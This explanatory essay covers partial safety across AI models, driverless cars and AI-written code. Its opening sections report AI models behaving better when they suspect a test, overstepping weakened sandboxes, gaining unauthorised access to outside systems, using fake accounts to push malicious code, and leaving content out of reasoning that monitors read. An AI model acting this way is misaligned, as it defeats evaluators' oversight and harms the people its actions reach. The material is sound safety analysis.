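The missing quantity is therefore how much the suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of this. Anthropic did use tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. This is more informative than the 96 per cent, since a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. But it doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

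In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), measured the effect more directly in a small experiment that gave models a task with an obvious, tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

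This is the best evidence here that the second bracket is no longer close to zero, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at what the examiners care about, so the model may have been responding to that hint rather than to the idea of a test. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the line, so some of the improvement seems to be real, unless the newer model had already guessed that it was being tested.

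A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. If that belief caused the behaviour, a model that knew its surroundings were real would behave better than its test results suggest. The investigation gives some reason to doubt that it did, because Mythos 5 frequently acted the same way in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

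XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in tests because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to find out whether it has noticed a test, but this method is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For example, 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to,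 although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. So if a transcript never mentions a test, that is now weaker evidence that the model didn't notice one. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

### From a test rate to a number of incidents

Taken at face value, the fall from 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent means that Mythos 5 oversteps about 12.6 times as often as Mythos 5.2. In 1,000 situations like those in the test, Mythos 5 would overstep 390 times and Mythos 5.2 would overstep 31 times. Total incidents would still rise if people used Mythos 5.2 in more than about 12.6 times as many such situations. In 20,000 of them, for example, it would overstep 620 times.

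That threshold assumes that the real rate fell as much as the test rate. If half of the remaining misbehaviour was absent from the tests only because the model recognised them, the real rate would be 6.2 per cent and a 6.3-fold growth in use would be enough. The added use must also be comparable to existing use. A million more people asking for recipes would add nothing, whereas a few thousand companies giving agents access to poorly protected servers might add a lot. Mythos 5.2 is cheaper and faster than Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had recently expanded the verification programmes, which also encourages wider use. But nothing in the release shows that better sandbox results prompted these decisions, so it isn't evidence of risk compensation.

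The 3.1 per cent rate comes from a sandbox that Anthropic weakened on purpose to see what the model would do, so it doesn't mean that the model oversteps in three of every hundred real tasks. The rate is useful for comparing models, but the number of real incidents also depends on how often similar conditions occur and on whether other protections work.

Anthropic's records show how much the conditions matter. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other internal work. The search found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, about one per 120 million transcripts, and no others as serious. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, where a faulty set-up had connected the models to the real internet.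 In AISI's separate test of Mythos 5, the figure was nine runs in 43, or about one in five. Neither figure measures how often this happens when customers use the models, which the search didn't cover. The search may also have missed cases, as an earlier, smaller one had.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers score the same way for every model. A model that becomes more capable in general may score higher on a safety benchmark without becoming safer. A truthfulness test, for instance, partly rewards knowing more facts. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, cite meta-analyses in which safety benchmark scores often correlate with general capability. They warn of "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary capability gains as safety gains.

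The sandbox test seems to measure more than capability. Mythos 5 was among Anthropic's most capable models but did far worse than Opus 5.5, while Mythos 5.2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, did about as well as Opus 5.5. Three models are too few to prove much, but a score that simply rose with capability wouldn't follow this pattern. Greater capability could still improve a safety score through evaluation awareness, even when the benchmark doesn't test knowledge or skill, because more capable models tend to be better at recognising tests.

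Fixed tests also don't measure what people can do with a model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to compare people working alone, the model working alone and the two together. They would calculate "uplift" by dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people without it. If unaided teams completed two harmful steps on average and assisted teams completed six, the uplift would be 3.

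On this kind of measure, Mythos 5.2 looks more worrying than its sandbox result suggests. Mowshowitz cites an exercise in which biology experts had 16 hours to work with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the results obtained with Opus 5.5. Such estimates are weaker evidence than results from a comparison group working unaided, and Anthropic judged that the model was still below the company's next threshold for biological risk. Still, a single safety score would not show that a release can be both better behaved and more useful to someone with bad intentions.

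### What a safety case adds

Developers need an argument to connect test results to a decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" of the kind other safety-critical industries use. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the safety case might claim that the agent rarely tries to exceed its permissions, that the sandbox would stop most attempts, and that a monitor would notice the rest in time for someone to shut the agent down. The 3.1 per cent figure supports only the first claim. Anyone reading the safety case could see this and ask whether the other two claims still hold if the model recognises tests and writes down less of its reasoning.

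OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets rules based on this approach for research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release. A model needs a review before it moves from one of these stages to the next. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The main advantage of these physical and technical limits is that they work however the model interprets its situation. A missing network connection restrains a model whether or not it classifies the situation as a test. Engineers do have to check that the connection is really missing, because in Anthropic's four incidents it was supposed to be missing but wasn't.

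Containment is harder to rely on after release, because customers buy agents to connect them to email, files and payments. The argument for safety then depends more on behavioural tests and monitoring, which evaluation awareness and hidden reasoning weaken. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, partly because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

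A developer that approves its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, including METR, would begin evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The published protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the right to publish. Assessors with that access could test whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, which has not yet been measured for Mythos 5.2.

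## Driverless cars and driver assistance

Cars provide firmer evidence about partially safe systems than AI models do, because regulators make companies report crashes and police records show how often human drivers have them. Companies have put imperfect driving software on public roads in two different ways. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis and adds new areas a few at a time. Tesla sells software that steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads, but the driver must keep watching.

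### One area at a time

Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company expands by running closed-course trials, then testing in phases on public roads.

In California it also needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues separate ones for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. According to a background paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver, and six have received permits to test without one. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, lost both of its driverless permits. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides separately who may charge fares, which can take months. In August 2026, it approved a filing that Waymo had first submitted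 in January (CPUC, 2026).

Until November 2025, the California DMV limited Waymo to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, for the most part, the city of Los Angeles. It then opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo was late to start using freeways, and a year later it was using them in only five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

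### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

Waymo's researchers took its crash data from the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and counted crashes regardless of fault. For human drivers, they used police records and mileage data from the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to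 the police. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. For crashes that set off an airbag, the reduction is also 82 per cent, without any such correction.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sets out the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently examined roughly 50 million Waymo miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical because data on driverless cars are much harder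 to sort through than data on human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) calls Austin an exception, although Waymo's own analysis shows 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there.

The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. Federal investigators are still examining a more troubling case from January 2026, when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

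The comparison has limits. It sets Waymo against the average human driver, including drunk and distracted ones, in cities with little snow. Waymo hasn't driven far enough to give a statistically meaningful result for deaths alone. The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169. The 82 per cent figure also doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo had the most trouble in 2026, because the human benchmark leaves them out.

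Cheap, safe taxis could also lead people to travel more, which would offset some of the safety gain. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased, but the threshold depends on what the rides replace. At Waymo's rates, a million miles that replace human driving prevent about 3.1 injury crashes, while a million additional miles cause about 0.67. Crashes would therefore rise only if the service created more than 4.6 extra miles for each human-driven mile it replaced, which seems unlikely unless most passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the train.

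### The same fault in every car

Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then classified some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The fault arose only when the two pieces of software ran together, so testing either one alone could have missed it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault affected all 3,067 vehicles that ran the release. The cars received 12 citations and hit nobody.

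Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but they don't all start doing so at once, as cars that share software can. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 per cent chance of stalling on any given day. If the causes are unrelated, about ten cars stall each day and the number rarely exceeds 20, which a city can handle. If they share one cause, all 1,000 stall together on about one day in 100, and none stall on the other days. The average is ten a day in both cases, so an average such as crashes per million miles doesn't distinguish between them.

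Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo installed its school-bus fix across the fleet in 12 days, in stages, which limits the damage if an update is bad. But in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

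Construction zones on freeways exposed a similar problem. On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Those two days account for 12 of the 13 incidents itemised in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Such clusters are to be expected when cars with identical software meet the same roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both, updated the software and began to resume it on 25 June.

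*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere, although the order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

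Waymo then filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. A recall in May 2025 covered 1,212, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), so one fault can now affect nearly four times as many cars. The first of the new recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no final remedy yet and is keeping its cars off freeways. The second concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then temporarily lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the update for this second recall by 6 November.

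The cars in a fleet can also fail together without a programming error. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports.

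If staff can answer 60 requests a minute from the cars, they can keep up with 50, but at 80 a minute, 1,200 requests are waiting after an hour. Each car may be behaving as its designers intended, so this is a small example of an ecosystem-level failure. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a report on LexisNexis that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

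California's new rules, announced in April 2026, let emergency officials direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News adds that the rules set new standards for remote staff, whose workload was the bottleneck during the power cut.

### When the driver has to keep watching

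Tesla's Autopilot kept a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver remained responsible for driving. NHTSA investigated it from 2021 to 2024 and identified 467 crashes that fell into recurring patterns. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At least 13 crashes were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's measures for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for such a permissive system.

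These numbers don't show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because NHTSA had no reliable crash rate to compare with the rate for similar drivers on similar roads. Tesla didn't know about every crash, because it mostly received data when an airbag or similar device went off. Airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that police record.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings for inattentive drivers. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was enough, because cars with the update were still crashing. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily turn it off.

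Tesla has since moved its customers towards a more capable successor, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles turns and traffic lights on city streets but still requires the driver to supervise. In January 2026 it stopped including Autopilot's steering function in new cars in the United States. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into about 2.9 million cars with the newer system, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. Tesla's approach to its own robotaxis was closer to Waymo's. It started in June 2025 in a limited part of Austin, with an employee in each car.

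Supervision is difficult because people pay less attention when there is rarely anything to notice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a task resembling airport baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Something similar seems to happen in cars. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for a month and found that those using a system that both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. The study was small, but it followed the same people as they got used to the technology.

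This can happen even to sensible drivers. Watching the road takes the same effort however good the software is, but it prevents fewer accidents as the software's errors become rarer. A thousand uneventful miles are also evidence that the next mile will be uneventful.

The remaining risk is the rate of software errors multiplied by the share that the driver misses. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and the driver misses one in 100 of them, causing one accident every 10,000 miles. If engineers cut errors to one every 10,000 miles but the driver now misses 30 per cent, there is one accident every 33,000 miles. The software makes a hundredth as many errors, but the car is only about three times safer. A smaller improvement could even make the car less safe. If errors only halve from the original rate and the driver misses three in 100, there is an accident every 6,700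 miles. Such a system would be in the dangerous valley if it still sold well.

Waymo avoids this particular problem because its cars don't depend on a passenger noticing a mistake. The software requests help when its confidence is low. This safeguard fails when the software is wrong but its confidence is high, as happened with the cars that drove into roadworks.

### Which conditions hold for AI agents

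Waymo's record supports the view that a partially safe system can do a lot of good. But Waymo operates where authorities track harm, its permits limit where it can drive, and a regulator can revoke them. Together, these conditions kept most of its failures small enough to correct. General-purpose AI agents, which do tasks such as writing software or handling accounts, only partly meet these conditions.

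Counting incidents is the weakest of these for AI agents. NHTSA's order covers even crashes with minor damage, whereas laws that require AI developers to report incidents mostly cover serious ones. An agent's mistake may also go unnoticed until somebody checks a ledger months later. Agents' work has no obvious equivalent of a mile driven, and few companies know how often their own staff used to make the same mistakes, so nobody can calculate a figure like Waymo's 82 per cent for agents in general.

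Limits are easier to set. A company can confine an agent to one folder or cap the payments it makes, much as the DMV restricts Waymo to approved areas. But the customer usually decides when to widen those limits, without having to show anyone evidence that this is safe. Developers also tend to release a general-purpose model for thousands of uses at once, so they can't learn from one small area before opening the next. Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos 5.2 is a partial exception, although its main purpose is to keep out malicious users.

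Withdrawing permission is even harder. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that people have downloaded. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to order the restriction or withdrawal of a general-purpose model. In the United States, no agency licenses AI agents task by task the way California licenses driverless cars street by street. Withdrawal is also practical only if users have an alternative. When California closed its freeways to Waymo, the cars could take ordinary streets and passengers could still find a human driver. A company that has replaced its accounts department with AI agents has no such alternative, especially if the remaining staff have lost the skill to do the work.

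Many agents currently depend on a user to review and approve their work, which makes them more like Autopilot than Waymo. As the agents improve, the user has less reason to read carefully. An agent that pays invoices below a fixed limit, keeps a complete record and is audited regularly would be closer to Waymo, because the company using it could measure its errors before raising the limit.

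## Software written by AI agents faster than people can check it

Programmers have handed more of their work to AI agents than people in most other professions have, and their tools record nearly every change they make. That makes software a good place to see what happens when AI produces more than people can review. A programmer submits a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads and approves before it joins the main code. An agent can write a pull request while the programmer does something else, but the colleague reads no faster than before.

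Suppose a team makes 400 changes a month, of which 2 per cent have serious faults. Colleagues review every change and catch three-quarters of the faults, so they stop six of the eight faulty changes and miss two. The team then adopts an agent that makes 1,000 changes a month, of which only 1 per cent are faulty, but the reviewers still have time for only 400. About four of the ten faulty changes fall among those 400, and the reviewers catch three of them. The team merges the other six without review, so seven faulty changes get through instead of two.

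The number of faults that get through is

f × (N − c × R),

where f is the share of changes with a fault, N is the number of changes, R is the number that people review and c is the share of faults they catch. To get back to two faults at 1,000 changes a month, the agent would need a fault rate of about 0.29 per cent, a seventh of the original. Alternatively, the team could keep the agent it has and stop at 500 changes, which is still 25 per cent more than it made before. It might reasonably prefer to do neither. Two and a half times the output for five extra faults a month is a good bargain if the faults are misaligned buttons, and a terrible one if they expose patients' records.

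### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this imbalance. They line up all tasks by how hard they are to automate and give each a position i between 0 and 1. The cost of having AI do a task is

cost to automate = i ÷ K,

where K combines computing power with the recorded knowledge that AI can learn from. The cost of having a person check the result is

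cost to check = w × t ÷ S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes for the true outcome to become known, and S is the stock of human experience. A compiler reports some coding errors within milliseconds, while a bad investment can look fine for years. Experience makes checking cheaper because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting.

A company automates a task when AI costs less than the wage w. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than B, the most it is willing to pay. In the simplest version of the model, doubling K doubles the share of tasks worth automating until AI can do them all. Nothing comparable drives the growth of S, because people gain experience only by spending time on the work.

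The two conditions divide work into four zones. The table gives an example of each from a software company.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: a sorting function with a full set of tests | Runaway risk zone: a redesign of customer records whose flaws may take years to appear |
| Costly to automate | Human artisan zone: rewiring a server room | Pure tacit zone: deciding what to build over the next decade |

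Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone the "verifiable share". Their "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap can understate the size of the runaway risk zone. If 60 per cent of tasks are cheap to automate, 50 per cent are affordable to check and 35 per cent are both, the gap is only 10 points, but 25 per cent of all tasks are in the runaway risk zone. They acknowledge that the size of this zone drives the danger, but use the gap as a rough gauge because it approaches the zone's size as AI becomes able to do everything.

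Two of the model's assumptions make it more pessimistic than it needs to be. First, it counts the whole wait for the outcome as part of the cost of checking, because the checker remains responsible until then. That fits an auditor whom clients can sue years later better than a programmer who spends 20 minutes on a pull request. Second, it assumes that unchecked AI work adds nothing to the economy's productive capacity. But 594 of the team's 600 unread changes are fine, and presumably useful. Companies ship unread code because most of it works, and a model that treats this code as worthless can't easily explain why they ship it.

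### Why there may be fewer people to check

The stock of experience, S, can also shrink. In the model, people build it by doing routine work or by practising, and it wears away at a constant rate d:

change in S = work + practice − d × S.

Over time S settles at (work + practice) ÷ d. Suppose people spend 50 per cent of their time on routine work and 10 per cent on practice, and experience wears away at 10 per cent a year (d = 0.1). S then settles at 6. If AI takes over enough routine work to cut people's share of time on it to 20 per cent, S eventually falls to 3 and checking takes twice as much effort. To keep S at 6, people would have to spend 40 per cent of their time practising.

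Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", because junior staff have traditionally learned by doing the routine tasks that companies automate first. They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assists them. The research measured employment, so it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking. Skills can also fade among people who keep their jobs.

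Experts may help to automate their own work, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". Whenever a senior programmer corrects an agent's code, the correction becomes a record that a developer can use to train the next agent. Experts as a group might do better to withhold what they know, but each gains by selling it before someone else does. The same records can also show reviewers where to look for mistakes and improve the tools they use for checking. Catalini and colleagues recommend collecting audited records and incident reports to improve those tools.

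### Who pays for a missed fault

A company may also cut back on checking while it still has plenty of reviewers. Suppose a serious fault costs the company £20,000 and its customers another £60,000, and a review costs £250 of an expert's time. If 2 per cent of changes are faulty and reviewers catch three-quarters of the faults, each review saves the company £300 on average, so it reviews every change. If the fault rate falls to 1 per cent, a review saves the company only £150, so it stops reviewing, although each review would still save the company and its customers £600 in total. The number of faults released per 100 changes then rises from 0.5 to 1, even though the agent makes half as many mistakes.

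Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks like good work until it fails. Its size is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where L is the amount of work that AI agents do, s is the share of it that people verify and τ is how closely it matches what people wanted. With the original team's numbers, this is 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000, which gives the six faults that nobody read. The formula leaves out the seventh, which a reviewer read and missed, because it treats verified work as safe.

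The main remedy Catalini and colleagues propose is liability. If the law made the company pay the full £80,000, it would save £600 with each review and go back to reviewing everything. In their model, liability raises B, the amount a company is willing to spend on checking. They expect software companies to end up selling guaranteed results, with compensation if the agent fails, and competing on how cheaply they can insure those guarantees. Insurers would then have a reason to demand audit logs and incident reports before covering an agent.

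Liability works best when a fault comes to light quickly and the victim can trace it. A fault that surfaces after five years may have passed through several companies' products, and the company responsible may no longer exist. Liability also doesn't directly increase the number of reviewers. Checking is affordable when w × t ÷ S is less than B, so if every company raises B at once and they bid up experts' wages by the same proportion, no more tasks become affordable to check until higher pay has attracted more people and they have been trained. Catalini and colleagues also expect the best experts to cluster in a few large firms that can afford to insure the risk, while everyone else relies on automation without guarantees.

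### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its developers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21 a month before the order and 44 by the end of that period, when the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

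To estimate how much of this was due to AI, they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By this measure, developers' own use of AI raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the data can't show whether AI caused it. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median request grew from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers therefore had more requests to read, and typically more code in each.

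The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 per cent to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 per cent to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 per cent to 21 per cent, while about half continued to receive a human approval with no comment.

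People were reviewing more pull requests, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were about 310 at the end, so the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. This fits the part of the model in which AI output outgrows human checking. It provides little evidence about the loss of experience, because the change took less than a year and the company was adding reviewers throughout.

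The best available sign of whether more faults got through is how often developers had to undo a change, known as a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the model, because there is no sign of a rise like the one in the team's case, where the share of changes with an undetected fault went from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught many faults, or the AI-written code was better to begin with.

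Reverts are a limited measure. Their share of all changes held steady, but the total grew, so the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times. Someone also has to notice a fault before undoing it, which is less likely when fewer people read the code. A security hole can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never prompt a revert. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of those fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code, or AI may have helped developers clear a backlog of old faults. He and colleagues lacked the records to tell the two apart, and they caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

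The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools. AI's effect on output was small and statistically uncertain in the company's older code, where a reviewer probably needs the most background knowledge.

### Code that never reaches a user

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that finished software has not multiplied along with code, as it should have if companies everywhere were shipping whatever their agents wrote. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

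Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

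Demirer and colleagues explain this with a chain of production in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with fresh effort, including human review. They estimate that the two substitute for each other very poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25. On this scale, 1 would mean moderate substitution and 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra effort to match. At 0.25, unlimited code would raise a stage's output by at most

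(1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ is how strongly the stage's output responds to the material coming in. If θ is one-half, the limit is 1.26, so even an infinite supply of code gets only 26 per cent more through that stage.

This is good news for anyone who worries about unchecked software. The human stages seem to limit releases, a form of balancing feedback, but the study doesn't establish that review in particular limits them. Demirer and colleagues build the need for review into their model, and releases could also be scarce because good ideas are scarce or because teams publish on a fixed schedule and put more into each release. The researchers also had little direct information about software quality.

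The two studies are compatible. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which come before projects and releases, and Demirer and colleagues also found a large rise in pull requests, of about 2.5 times. But human review could come to slow development less. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company they studied began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so people no longer had to look at them.

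### Measuring whether an agent is reliable

A company that can't review everything needs to know which agents and which changes it can trust, and an average success rate is a poor guide. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, deliberately made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

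They scored the consistency of results on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because a user knows what to expect from it. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. They measured robustness by dividing the success rate under altered conditions by the normal rate. They also asked each agent how confident it was after finishing, and compared its stated confidence with the results.

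Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Agents remained inconsistent from one run to the next, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Many handled a broken tool well but did poorly when someone reworded the same request. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, broke rules less often, and their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. These results cover only two sets of tasks, which is limited evidence about agents in general, and stronger models have come out since.

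An agent would help reviewers most by distinguishing its good work from its bad, which it may be unable to do even if it accurately estimates how often it fails. If the team's agent could flag its doubtful changes perfectly, all ten faulty ones would be among the 400 that people read. The reviewers would catch seven or eight, so two or three would get through instead of seven. Recent agents had become better at making this distinction in customer service but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest had become worse.

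Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety separately, using the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the harm when it does, because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise warns that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It adds recoverability and governability to the properties to test in agents that act on the outside world. Recoverability matters a great deal in software because a team can undo a bad change to a web page in minutes but can't undo a leak of customers' passwords.

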